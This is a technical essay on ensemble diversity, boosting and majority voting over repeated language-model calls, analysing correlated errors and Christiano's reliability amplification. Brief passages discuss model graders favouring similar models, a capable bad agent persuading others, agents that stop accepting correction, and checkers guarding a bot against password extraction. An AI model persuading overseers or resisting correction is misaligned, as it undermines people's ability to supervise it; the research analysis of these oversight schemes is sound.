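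For independent copies of one model, the expected table depends only on p̄ and the variance of p(x), so all four measures carry the same information as the effective number of votes and can mislead in the same way.

### How well the measures predict the vote

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared these four measures and six others with ensemble accuracy in four experiments. In the first, they simulated voters of equal accuracy and made every pair about equally dependent. In the second, they enumerated the ways three voters can each get 18 of 30 questions right. The other two experiments used actual classifiers. In one, they trained 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier different measurements. In the other, they used bagging and randomly generated linear rules on two further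 data sets, one of them artificial.

| Ensembles | Strength of the rank correlation between diversity and performance |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with all pairs equally dependent | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All arrangements of 30 questions | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Breast tumour classifiers | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Bagged and randomly generated classifiers | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The measures predicted the vote's performance almost perfectly in the first experiment but poorly for actual classifiers. Among the tumour classifiers, ensembles with higher double fault, meaning more shared errors, improved slightly more on their best member, the opposite of what would be expected. Individual measures sometimes did well in the last experiment. On one data set, double fault had a correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of a vote over bagged neural networks.

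An example from the enumeration shows how averaging over pairs can mislead. Each of the three voters is right on 18 of the 30 questions, and the average ρ is slightly negative, at −0.06. But the first two voters are wrong together on eight questions, more than if their errors were independent, while the other two pairs are wrong together on only two and three. The majority is right on 17 questions (56.7%), one fewer than each voter alone.

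The same numbers allow a very different result:

| Voters who are right | Questions in their example | Questions in another arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | 3 |
| Two | 10 | 22 |
| One | 13 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 56.7% | 83.3% |

Each voter can still be right on exactly 18 questions in the second arrangement. Average disagreement, double fault and ρ are the same in both columns, as are five of the other measures that Kuncheva and Whitaker studied. The second vote does better because it wastes fewer right answers. All three voters are wrong on four questions, which hurts the vote no more than two wrong answers on each would, and at least two voters are right on nearly all the others.

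Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that diversity is a sound aim but that nobody had yet found a measure of it that helps build better ensembles. They recommended Q, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret. In a related study, *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers*, Shipp and Kuncheva examined ten ways of combining classifiers. The only positive finding they reported concerned double fault and a measure based on how much the number of right votes varies from question to question.

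### Diversity and margins

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, worked out why the measures behave so similarly. They took six measures, including disagreement and double fault, and rewrote each in terms of just two quantities. One is the voters' average accuracy, P. The other is Σl², where l is the number of voters who are wrong on a training example and the sum runs over all examples. With L voters and N examples, for instance,

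double fault = Σl² / (NL(L − 1)) − (1 − P) / (L − 1)

At a fixed accuracy, all six measures indicate more diversity when Σl² is smaller. Fixing the accuracy also fixes the total number of wrong votes, so the sum is smallest when those votes are spread evenly, with L(1 − P) on every example. Every example then has a margin of 2P − 1, the highest value that the smallest margin can reach. Tang and colleagues concluded that maximising diversity at a fixed accuracy amounts to maximising the smallest margin, if the maximum is attainable. Larger margins on the training data give better guarantees for new examples, so this result would connect diversity with the theory of boosting.

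The maximum is rarely attainable, however. Three voters with 60% accuracy would need exactly 1.2 wrong votes on every question, which is impossible. Short of the maximum, a small Σl² doesn't guarantee a large minimum margin. Both arrangements of the 30 questions have a Σl² of 62, but the minimum margin is −1/3 in the first and −1 in the second. The first arrangement has a larger minimum margin but a less accurate vote, so the minimum margin is not a reliable guide to the vote's accuracy either.

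Tang and colleagues also tested building an ensemble by maximising a diversity measure. They used eleven two-class data sets, splitting each at random into training and test data 100 times. For each split they trained 300 support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. They started the ensemble with the machine that had the lowest training error, then kept adding whichever machine raised the measured diversity most, until it had 150 members.

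| Task | Single machine | Vote chosen by disagreement | Vote chosen by double fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| Waveforms | 9.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Ringnorm (artificial data) | 1.6% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Breast cancer | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.4% |

Choosing members by diversity beat a single machine on only two of the eleven data sets. The comparison doesn't include a vote over randomly chosen machines, so part of the poor results may come from weak machines in the pool rather than the selection method. Selecting by diversity can work, as it did for Margineantu and Dietterich, who kept the boosted trees that agreed least. But their candidates came from AdaBoost, which had already used the labels to determine what each tree should learn.

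### Diversity as AdaBoost proceeds

Kuncheva and Whitaker suspected that diversity might predict accuracy better in AdaBoost ensembles, whose members vary more. In *A Study on Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Shipp (2004) tracked the average Q as AdaBoost added up to 100 classifiers on two medical data sets, one on diabetes and the other on survival after surgery.

With linear classifiers, Q stayed close to 1 throughout and the training error hardly changed. Quadratic classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, behaved the same way on the survival data, but on the diabetes data Q fell to about 0.8. With neural networks, Q fell quickly over the first twenty rounds and then slowly to about 0.2. AdaBoost therefore doesn't guarantee much diversity if the learner cannot respond to the new weights, as Breiman also found with linear discriminant analysis. Other linear learners can respond,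 and Kuncheva, Skurichina and Duin (2002) found that boosting made such classifiers more diverse but bagging did not.

The most diverse ensembles were not reliably the most accurate on new cases:

| Classifier | Test error, diabetes | Test error, survival |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Quadratic | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Neural network | 22.8% | 27.3% |

Shipp hoped that a levelling-off in Q would show when to stop adding classifiers, but Q was too weakly related to the training error. Stopping at the lowest Q did save work. For neural networks, it cut the average ensemble from 100 members to about 64 on the diabetes data and 65 on the survival data, and changed the test error by less than half a percentage point. The neural network results are fragile, because when Shipp repeated the diabetes experiment with upgraded software and a shorter training limit, the training error fell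 rapidly to zero and the test error was higher.

Wood and colleagues compared bagging with AdaBoost and a second boosting method on artificial data, using decision trees with a single split. As the bagged ensemble grew, only the contribution of diversity changed. In the boosted ensembles, the contributions of bias and variance also changed, because later members specialised in different parts of the data. A rising diversity score is therefore easier to interpret in bagging than in boosting.

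### An audit of language-model ensembles

People who combine different language models often use diversity measures to choose them. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested this practice on 30 models and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each of the 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models, Kim subtracted the best member's accuracy from the majority vote's accuracy.

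In every group, some member was right on questions that the best member missed. But a vote of three beat its best member in only 9.98% of groups. In practice nobody knows for certain which member is best, so Kim also chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 18.71% of groups. Over all 31,900 groups the vote won in 1.27%, but this figure is less informative because Kim counted ties as wrong, so a pair could never beat its better member.

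Kim then asked whether five diversity measures predicted the vote's gain. "Strict diversity" is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, b + c + d in the two-by-two table. Jaccard overlap, d/(b + c + d), is the share of those questions that both get wrong. Focal diversity, which other researchers designed for choosing language models, depends on how many members fail when a given member does. The results table covers groups of three models. Its second column shows the share of each measure's variation explained by the group's best and average accuracy. The last column shows how well each measure predicts the gain with both accuracies held constant.

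| Measure | Variation explained by accuracy | Correlation with the vote's gain | The same, with accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | 98.9% | −0.65 | +0.34 |
| Disagreement | 92.2% | −0.67 | +0.29 |
| Double fault | 85.7% | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Jaccard overlap | 56.4% | +0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.54 | +0.05 |

Taken at face value, the third column suggests that diversity hurts a vote. But strict diversity had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the models' average error rate, so it was almost a restatement of how inaccurate they were. Two identities explain part of this. A question that both models miss adds two errors, and one that only one of them misses adds one, so

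average error = double fault + ½ · disagreement

Strict diversity is the sum of disagreement and double fault, and therefore

strict diversity = average error + ½ · disagreement

The second identity leads to a correlation of 0.991 only if disagreement also rises and falls with the error rate, as it did among these models. Disagreement and double fault are not separate pieces of evidence, because the first identity means that one more percentage point of disagreement always comes with half a point less double fault when average accuracy is fixed. The last two columns don't show this exact relation because Kim converted the values to ranks first.

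Double faults, where two members get the same question wrong, were the most stable signal that remained. With accuracy held constant, groups with more of them gained less from voting in nearly every check, including on a second benchmark, TruthfulQA. The correlation ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 in the main checks, but it was weak on hard questions and almost vanished among nine models from Chinese developers. Double faults were also of little use for predicting which groups of three would outvote their best member. Ranking by double faults would place a group that did so above one that did not about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

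The main analysis used only the 356 of 500 questions on which all 30 models gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the rest. However, Kim got similar results when each group kept every question its own members had answered readably. The models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, which makes a group's best member hard to beat. Copies of one model all have the same expected accuracy, so the audit is better evidence about mixing models than about repeated calls.

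### Why boosting doesn't need a diversity measure

Schapire's three-hypothesis construction shows that the diversity of two voters can have little effect on the result. In the three examples with 30% errors, Q between the first two hypotheses ranges from −1 to 1, but the bound on the vote's error is the same in all three because the third hypothesis decides the vote whenever the first two disagree.

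Boosting favours a new hypothesis that is right, especially where earlier ones were wrong, whereas maximising disagreement favours contradicting a right answer just as much as correcting a wrong one. If an ensemble is right on 90% of yes-or-no training examples, a new voter that always disagrees with it is wrong on that 90%. This may be why selecting by disagreement did so badly in the tests by Tang and colleagues. Selecting by double fault, which penalises only shared errors, usually did less damage.

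Webb and Zheng's results fit this account, since MultiBoosting did slightly better than AdaBoost even though its voters were less diverse. The textbook chapter *Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* calls it ironic that methods such as AdaBoost, which create diversity indirectly, have succeeded, while attempts to measure diversity and build ensembles from the measurements have not.

Double fault is the most defensible of the simple measures for choosing voters, but computing it requires the correct answers, which can also be used to count the vote's errors directly.

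## How often repeated calls to a language model fail together

Self-consistency means asking a language model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning separately in each call, but the vote counts only the final answers. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that self-consistency raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and by 11.0 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems.

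The calls are independent copies because they share a model and a prompt and get no feedback from one another. The gains from voting must have come mostly from problems where the model's most probable answer was right but many calls gave a different one. Recent measurements on other tasks show much smaller gains and some losses.

### Where more votes stop helping

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether AI-written work met a specific requirement, such as not revealing hidden instructions. Human annotators supplied the right answers. Six models each judged the same items nine times. The table shows how many points voting changed their scores by on transcripts of AI agents writing code.

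| Model | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes. On research reports, where single judgements were more accurate, no model gained more than 1.2 points.

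GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy because it had many items with p(x) below one half. It was wrong in most of its nine runs on 19.8% of the coding items. On those items, a single judgement was right 10.5% of the time, a vote of three 6.5%, a vote of five 4.4% and a vote of seven 2.4%. A vote of nine was right 0% of the time, but only because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to select these items.

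These losses can lower plain accuracy by at most 2.1 points (10.5% of 19.8%). The score fell further, by 3.6 points, because it is an average over four categories and over met and unmet requirements, so a few items in a small group can change it a lot. The test used only about 170 coding items.

On other questions, the right answer hardly ever appears. In a test reported in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions sixteen times each. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared at least once in 87.7%. In the remaining 12.3%, all sixteen calls failed. That would happen only about 5% of the time on a question with p(x) = 0.17, so p(x) is probably lower than that on most of these questions. The cases where all sixteen calls failed make up 57% of those where the majority was wrong, and no way of choosing among the sixteen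 answers could have corrected them.

More votes can also help at first and then hurt. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites two results from 2024. As calls were added, the accuracy of a vote over GPT-3.5 answers rose and then fell, while a vote over GPT-4-Turbo judgements became slightly less accurate. The paper explains these curves by pairing questions whose effects cancel. If a single call is right 80% of the time on one yes-or-no question and 20% of the time on another, voting scores 50% on average across the two for any odd number of votes, because it gains on the first exactly what it loses on the second. The shape of the curve therefore depends only on the questions left unpaired.

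### What two calls per question reveal

Estimating p(x) for every question takes many calls, but Liu shows that two calls per question, on a set of questions with known answers, are enough to bound the effect of voting. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over three calls changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is at most p(1 − p) in absolute value. Two calls disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so voting over three calls can change overall accuracy by at most half the rate of disagreement.

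Liu tested small models on two yes-or-no tasks: judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and judging whether a sentence answers a question. On the second task, two calls to Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to about 0.6% of questions at a low temperature, which makes the model's word choices less random. After allowing for sampling error, Liu concluded that voting over three calls could add at most 0.46 percentage points to accuracy.

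Two calls can also be enough to prove that voting helps. Three votes must be more accurate than one if exactly one of the two calls is right more than twice as often as both are wrong. Two settings that Liu chose in advance, both with a very high temperature, met this condition, and three votes raised accuracy by 3.2 and 4.7 points. For Llama 3.1-8B on one task, five votes lowered accuracy by 0.06 points at a temperature of 0.2 and raised it by 2.57 points at 2.0. But the higher temperature also made single calls less accurate, so part of the gain only made up for that loss.

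If the condition fails, voting may help or hurt, and the results of two calls per question may not show which. For example, one model might be right 90% of the time on most questions and 20% of the time on the rest, while another is always right on 57.6% of questions and right 43.3% of the time on the others. For both models, exactly one of the two calls is right on 20.8% of questions and both are wrong on 13.6%. Yet a majority vote over three calls makes the first model more accurate and the second less accurate.

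### The AIMO 3 correlation estimates

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) seems to show that repeated calls hardly fail together. It describes an entry to AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems try to solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The entry ran gpt-oss-120b up to eight times per problem and took a weighted vote. All 19 of the study's estimates of the correlation between attempts, some of which come from other models, are negative. Nitarach concluded that there was no correlation left for varied prompts to remove.

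However, the estimates follow from the formula alone. If v of the N attempts at a problem are right, and p̂ = v/N, the study's estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

The fraction v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. Replacing v with Np̂ turns it into p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1), and the numerator becomes

p̂ · [(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂) / (N − 1)

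Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

ρ̂ = −1 / (N − 1)

The number of right attempts cancels out, so the estimate depends only on the total number of attempts. It is undefined if all the attempts were right or all were wrong. Every value in the study fits this formula.

| Reported correlation | Number of problems | N for which −1/(N − 1) gives this value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.500 | 11 | 3 |
| −0.250 | 1 | 5 |
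| −0.167 | 2 | 7 |
| −0.143 | 2 | 8 |
| −0.100 | 1 | 11 |
| −0.067 | 2 | 16 |

The runs behind these estimates were set to make 3, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. N values of 7 and 11 could come from problems where some attempts gave no answer, or where the system cancelled the remaining attempts once enough agreed. Nitarach noticed that the estimate must be −0.500 when N is 3, but treated the estimates for larger N as measurements.

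The result is always negative because the formula compares each attempt at a problem with the average of all the attempts at that problem. Similarly, once an ace is drawn from a small, well-shuffled deck, the next card is less likely to be an ace.

Measuring whether attempts fail on the same problems requires averaging accuracy and the rate at which pairs of attempts are both right over all problems, then subtracting the squared accuracy from the pair rate. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of ten problems. It gets six problems right every time, two right four times and two right never. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and two random attempts at the same problem are both right 64.3% of the time, compared with 49% if one attempt's success were unrelated to the other's. Dividing the difference by the variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, gives an error correlation of about 0.73. The study's formula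 skips the eight problems with uniform results and gives −0.143 for the other two.

Other figures in the study suggest that the true correlation across problems was positive. Nitarach estimated an accuracy of 69% per attempt by assuming that every problem was equally hard. In that case, all twenty attempts at a problem would fail less than once in ten billion times. But the competition's organisers found that twenty attempts with gpt-oss-120b included a right answer on only about 45.5 of the 50 problems, so every attempt typically failed on four or five. A hundred attempts included a right answer on about 49.

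The scores also varied less from run to run than chance alone would produce if all 50 problems were equally hard. Over 21 runs of the same configuration, the number of problems solved had a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with the roughly 2.9 expected by chance. One would expect a smaller spread if the model consistently solved many of the problems and consistently failed on others.

### Mixing prompts

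Nitarach's trial of varied prompts does not depend on the faulty formula. The usual prompt was to explore, plan and verify. The three alternatives were to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, and to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. The model made eight attempts at each problem. When all eight used the usual prompt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs, with a range of 34 to 42. It solved 40 with five usual and three alternative prompts, 40 with three usual and five alternative, and 38 with two attempts for each of the four prompts.

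Each mix ran only once. With a standard deviation of 1.7, a single run can easily land 3.6 problems above or below the baseline average by chance, so none of the three results is distinguishable from no effect. The three results average 39.3, the same as the baseline, so a gain of more than about two problems is unlikely, but a small gain or loss is still possible. Reliably detecting a difference of one problem would take about 45 runs of each configuration, and the competition allowed one submission a day. Nitarach's claim that more diversity steadily lowers the score is therefore stronger than the data support.

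A single run can be misleading. A prompt that told the model to begin by writing code scored 41 on its first run, higher than any mix, but 38 and 34 on later runs.

Mixing prompts replaces each prompt's p(x) with an average over the prompts. It can help on a problem only if the alternative prompts succeed where the usual one tends to fail, and it loses correct votes on problems where they are weaker. The alternatives may well have been weaker, since using each of them alone for all eight attempts scored 37, 39 and 36, although these too were single runs. Changing the model made a larger difference. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with eight attempts per problem. With 32 attempts it scored only 26 in one run, because each attempt had less time.

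*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), an evaluation on legal documents, also found no clear benefit from varying the request. On 30 decisions, voting over three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, while voting over requests in three different conditions raised it by between 0.19 and 1.11 points. On 93 further decisions, however, the varied vote raised the accuracy of Gemini-3.5-Flash by 0.36 points but lowered that of two other models by 0.65 and 1.02 points.

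### Whether other models make better voters

In their study of numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič found an error correlation of 0.906 between repeated answers from one model and 0.591 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model therefore carry about as much information as 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models about as much as 1.65. Raising the temperature changed the error of a group's average by at most about 1%.

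Groups that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups made of copies of one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best group of copies, because a mixture also includes weaker models.

More capable models can also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some overlap is unavoidable because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

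Multiple-choice tests show whether models also choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers behind two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors.

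The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they fail on the same questions. Comparing it with random choice also assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one wrong option attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two split the rest, two models with nothing else in common agree 59% of the time when both are wrong. The cause of the agreement hardly matters for a vote, since a wrong answer chosen by most models wins either way, but it does matter for anyone hoping to find less similar voters.

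Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for questions with a wrong answer that attracts many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and counted only agreement beyond that rate. They then tested whether models make less similar errors when their writing is less similar. They measured similarity in writing by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together rather than separately, after adjusting for how often each character occurs.

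On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. It barely changed with similarity in meaning, with values of 0.141 and 0.139. The link with writing was modest and, when the ten benchmarks were considered separately, statistically clear on only four. Still, it suggests that a user could look for less correlated voters by comparing their writing, without knowing the correct answers.

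In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their similarity measure, which resembles Cohen's kappa, uses the probabilities that two models assign to each option and subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Unlike a correlation of errors, it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

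Goel and colleagues studied the use of models to supervise other models. They had nine models grade answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will accept the wrong answer, so adding similar graders protects little against such errors.

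However, strong models do not always fail together. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini-3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. If overlap means the share of items missed by at least one of two models that both missed, independent errors at similar rates would overlap by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the transcripts, and the measured overlaps imply an error correlation of only about 0.2. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two tended to overlook missing steps.

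In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of 305 questions correctly. The vote lost to the best model but beat eleven of the fifteen. It made 38% fewer errors than the average model, which scored 74.6%, although the paper concludes that majority voting does not help. The vote improved on the average because the models often failed on different questions. All fifteen were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on only five. However, models that missed the same question usually chose the same wrong option.

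Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a ruling more recent than the models' training data. Even so, someone who knew which model was best would have done better using it alone than taking a vote. Similarly, in the diversity audit of 30 models, a vote among three models rarely beat the best of the three.

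### Tasks split into small steps

Voting works best when the right answer is the model's most probable answer to every question. Meyerson and colleagues tried to ensure this in their million-move puzzle by making each question as small as possible. Each prompt included only the information needed for one move, which also kept irrelevant earlier output from interfering with the model's answer.

Their voting rule accepts an answer once it leads every other by k votes. In the worst case, where all wrong calls give the same answer, a right answer with probability p wins with probability

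1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps, so a run of about a million steps has a 99.9% chance of having no errors. Without voting at each step, the chance of a perfect run is effectively zero. Voting over whole solutions would not help, because practically none of them would be right.

This calculation assumes that p is equally high on every step. A single step with p = 0.4, where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, would reduce the chance of a perfect run to 23%. Requiring a lead of six votes instead of three would lower it further, to 8%. The method therefore needs steps on which no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In the Towers of Hanoi the steps are known in advance, but Meyerson and colleagues left open how a system could divide other tasks into suitable steps by itself.

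## What refocusing would require of repeated calls

Paul Christiano's October 2016 proposal for reliability amplification likewise assumes that there are no steps on which the model usually fails. Refocusing would have to work without that assumption.

### Christiano's three agents

Christiano wanted to build a capable system out of many calls to a weaker agent. Because errors compound, each round of combining calls needs a matching step that makes the system more reliable.

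The proposed step samples three agents, each with a small probability ε of being bad. The agents discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each approves or rejects the three proposals. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. A plain majority vote would not be enough, because many different actions may be acceptable. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers cannot agree on one, the vote cannot rule out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

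Two or more of the three agents are bad with a probability of about 3ε², and the scheme then fails. Exactly one is bad with a probability of about 3ε. If q is the chance that the bad agent's proposal wins in that case, then

failure rate ≈ 3qε + 3ε²

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, explained why choosing randomly among the three proposals doesn't help. A random choice makes q one third, which leaves the failure rate at about ε, so the good agents must win more than two thirds of these votes to reduce it. If ε is 1%, lowering q to 20% gives a failure rate of about 0.6%, and lowering it to zero gives 0.03%.

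Even this best case requires a reliable agent to start with. If combining calls multiplies the failure rate by ten and q is zero, a full cycle turns ε into 300ε², which is an improvement only if ε is below one in 300.

A low q depends on good agents recognising good proposals, and on all the agents having similar abilities. A much more capable bad agent could persuade the others or propose something whose flaws they cannot see. Long tasks also require the agents to agree on a shared plan. Otherwise, the first vote commits the system to one agent's private plan, and the other two can't take over if that agent fails later.

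### The objection about bad inputs

Christiano's agents fail when a bad one happens to be drawn. A good agent behaves well on every input, so the failure rate on any input is at most ε, and p(x) is at least 1 − ε everywhere. This is close to the constant p(x) under which voting works best.

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who wrote the newsletter, questioned this assumption in a comment when the proposal was republished in early 2019. If an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, the scheme raises the failure rate on them. Shah suggested that the scheme might instead be meant for failures of motivation, where an agent stops accepting correction regardless of the input. But Shah asked how such a failure could arise except in response to some input.

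Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that a good agent must be good on all inputs, and referred to the separate problem of "security amplification", which means making inputs that cause failure harder to find. That defines the scope of the scheme but doesn't explain where failures come from. In the next issue of the newsletter, Shah wrote that the same confusion remained.

That issue describes one idea for security amplification, which is to write a subquestion in many ways and choose one at random. If the original wording always causes failure but only one wording in ten does, p(x) rises from zero to 0.9, and a vote over three fresh rewordings errs only 2.8% of the time. Rewording won't help if the difficulty lies in the content of the question.

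### Checkers that vote

Watts and Sokol tested a related scheme in their 2026 paper *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A language model proposes an answer, and several identical checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the process repeats with a new answer.

Watts and Sokol's first task was a single mathematics problem that GPT-4o-mini almost always solved at first. But after a scripted reply insisting on a plausible wrong answer, it answered wrongly 62 times out of 100. Watts and Sokol then required four of six checkers to approve an answer. Of the first 1,000 answers to pass, 15.6% were wrong, and checked answers cost 6.6 times as much as unchecked ones. On a second task, where an attacker tries to get a password out of a customer service bot, the failure rate was 3.2% with checkers and 22% (11 of 50 attempts) without them.

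A majority vote over the pressured answers would probably not have fixed the first task, since most of those answers were wrong. The checkers could fix it because they approved 73% of right answers but only 21% of wrong ones. They also received only the problem and the final answer, without the misleading reply, so they had an easier question than the model that produced the answer.

Watts and Sokol proved that the failure rate can fall exponentially as computation increases if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is huge. If the answer the checkers approve most often is wrong, adding more checkers and requiring more approvals makes the system select it more reliably.

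### More draws from the same p(x)

More calls with the same prompt improve the chance that the right answer appears at least once, but not necessarily the chance of selecting it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if the right answer is possible at all, the chance that it appears approaches 100% with more calls, even on questions where the vote's accuracy approaches zero. On a two-answer question with p(x) = 0.2, nine calls include a right answer 87% of the time, but their majority is right only 2% of the time.

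Randomly varying the model does not avoid this problem. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) considers a vote over copies of a model whose parameters have been randomly changed. As the number of copies grows, the vote converges on the answer that such copies give most often. If they give one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a vote of 200 copies returns the more common answer at least 98% of the time. The same proof applies to ordinary repeated calls. Random changes help on a question only if they happen to make the right answer the most common one, and nothing steers them towards doing so.

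Liu points out that drawing a new prompt at random for each call is still a single fixed procedure, with one p(x) for each question. Refocusing has to change p(x) in response to known failures and raise it above one half on questions where it was below.

### Boosting's parts in a system of calls

Each part of boosting has a counterpart in repeated calls.

| Boosting | Repeated calls |
|---|---|
| Training examples | A pool of past questions |
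| Labels | An answer key, a program that tests answers, or a judge |
| Weights | How much each past question counts when someone prepares the next version |
| Weak learner | The procedure that turns the weighted pool into a new prompt, new context or a fine-tuned model |
| Hypothesis | The model with that prompt, context or fine-tuning held fixed |
| Final vote | A vote of all the versions on a new question |

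The weak learner corresponds to the whole procedure for adapting the language model, rather than to the model alone. The procedure might be a person who reads the failures and rewrites the instructions, a program that adds corrected examples to the prompt, or further training. Boosting's guarantee applies only if this procedure can produce a version with an edge on every weighting of the pool. A capable model does not ensure this, since it may ignore the new instructions or make the same mistakes despite them.

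A single new question cannot be reweighted, because it always has all the weight. The user also doesn't know whether the first answer was wrong. The versions must therefore be developed on the pool, where the answers are known, and then applied unchanged to new questions. This works only if the improvements on the pool carry over to new questions. A prompt that lists the pool's questions with their answers could score 100% on the pool without helping on a new question, so the edge should be measured on questions that were not used to write the prompt.

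### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model's first call is wrong on 240 of a pool of 1,000 two-answer questions and, for now, that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Rebalancing the pool gives half the weight to the 240 failures and half to the 760 successes, so each failure counts about 3.2 times as much as a success.

If a refocused call still fails on all 240 and on nothing else, its error on the rebalanced pool is 50%, so it has no edge. Telling the model that its last answer was wrong may do no better. If the model always switches its answer, it gets all 240 failures right and all 760 successes wrong, so its error is again 50%.

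Now suppose the refocused call recovers 80 of the failures but breaks 38 of the successes.

| | Refocused call right | Refocused call wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First call right | 722 | 38 |
| First call wrong | 80 | 160 |

The second call is still wrong on two thirds of the old failures and is now wrong on 5% of the old successes. Its error on the rebalanced pool is the average of the two, about 36%, so its edge is about 14 percentage points. The two calls disagree on 118 questions, and a third call can be used to decide those. Total error depends on how accurate the third call is on them.

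| Arbiter | Wrong on disagreements | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 16.0% |
| Wrong on 30% | 30% | 19.5% |
| Always sides with the refocused call | 32% | 19.8% |
| Guesses | 50% | 21.9% |
| Always sides with the first call | 68% | 24.0% |

An arbiter that is wrong on 30% of disagreements is barely worth adding here, because the refocused call alone is wrong on 19.8% of questions. An arbiter that guesses does worse than the refocused call alone. No arbiter can bring the error below 16%, because both calls are wrong on 160 questions, which are never sent to the arbiter.

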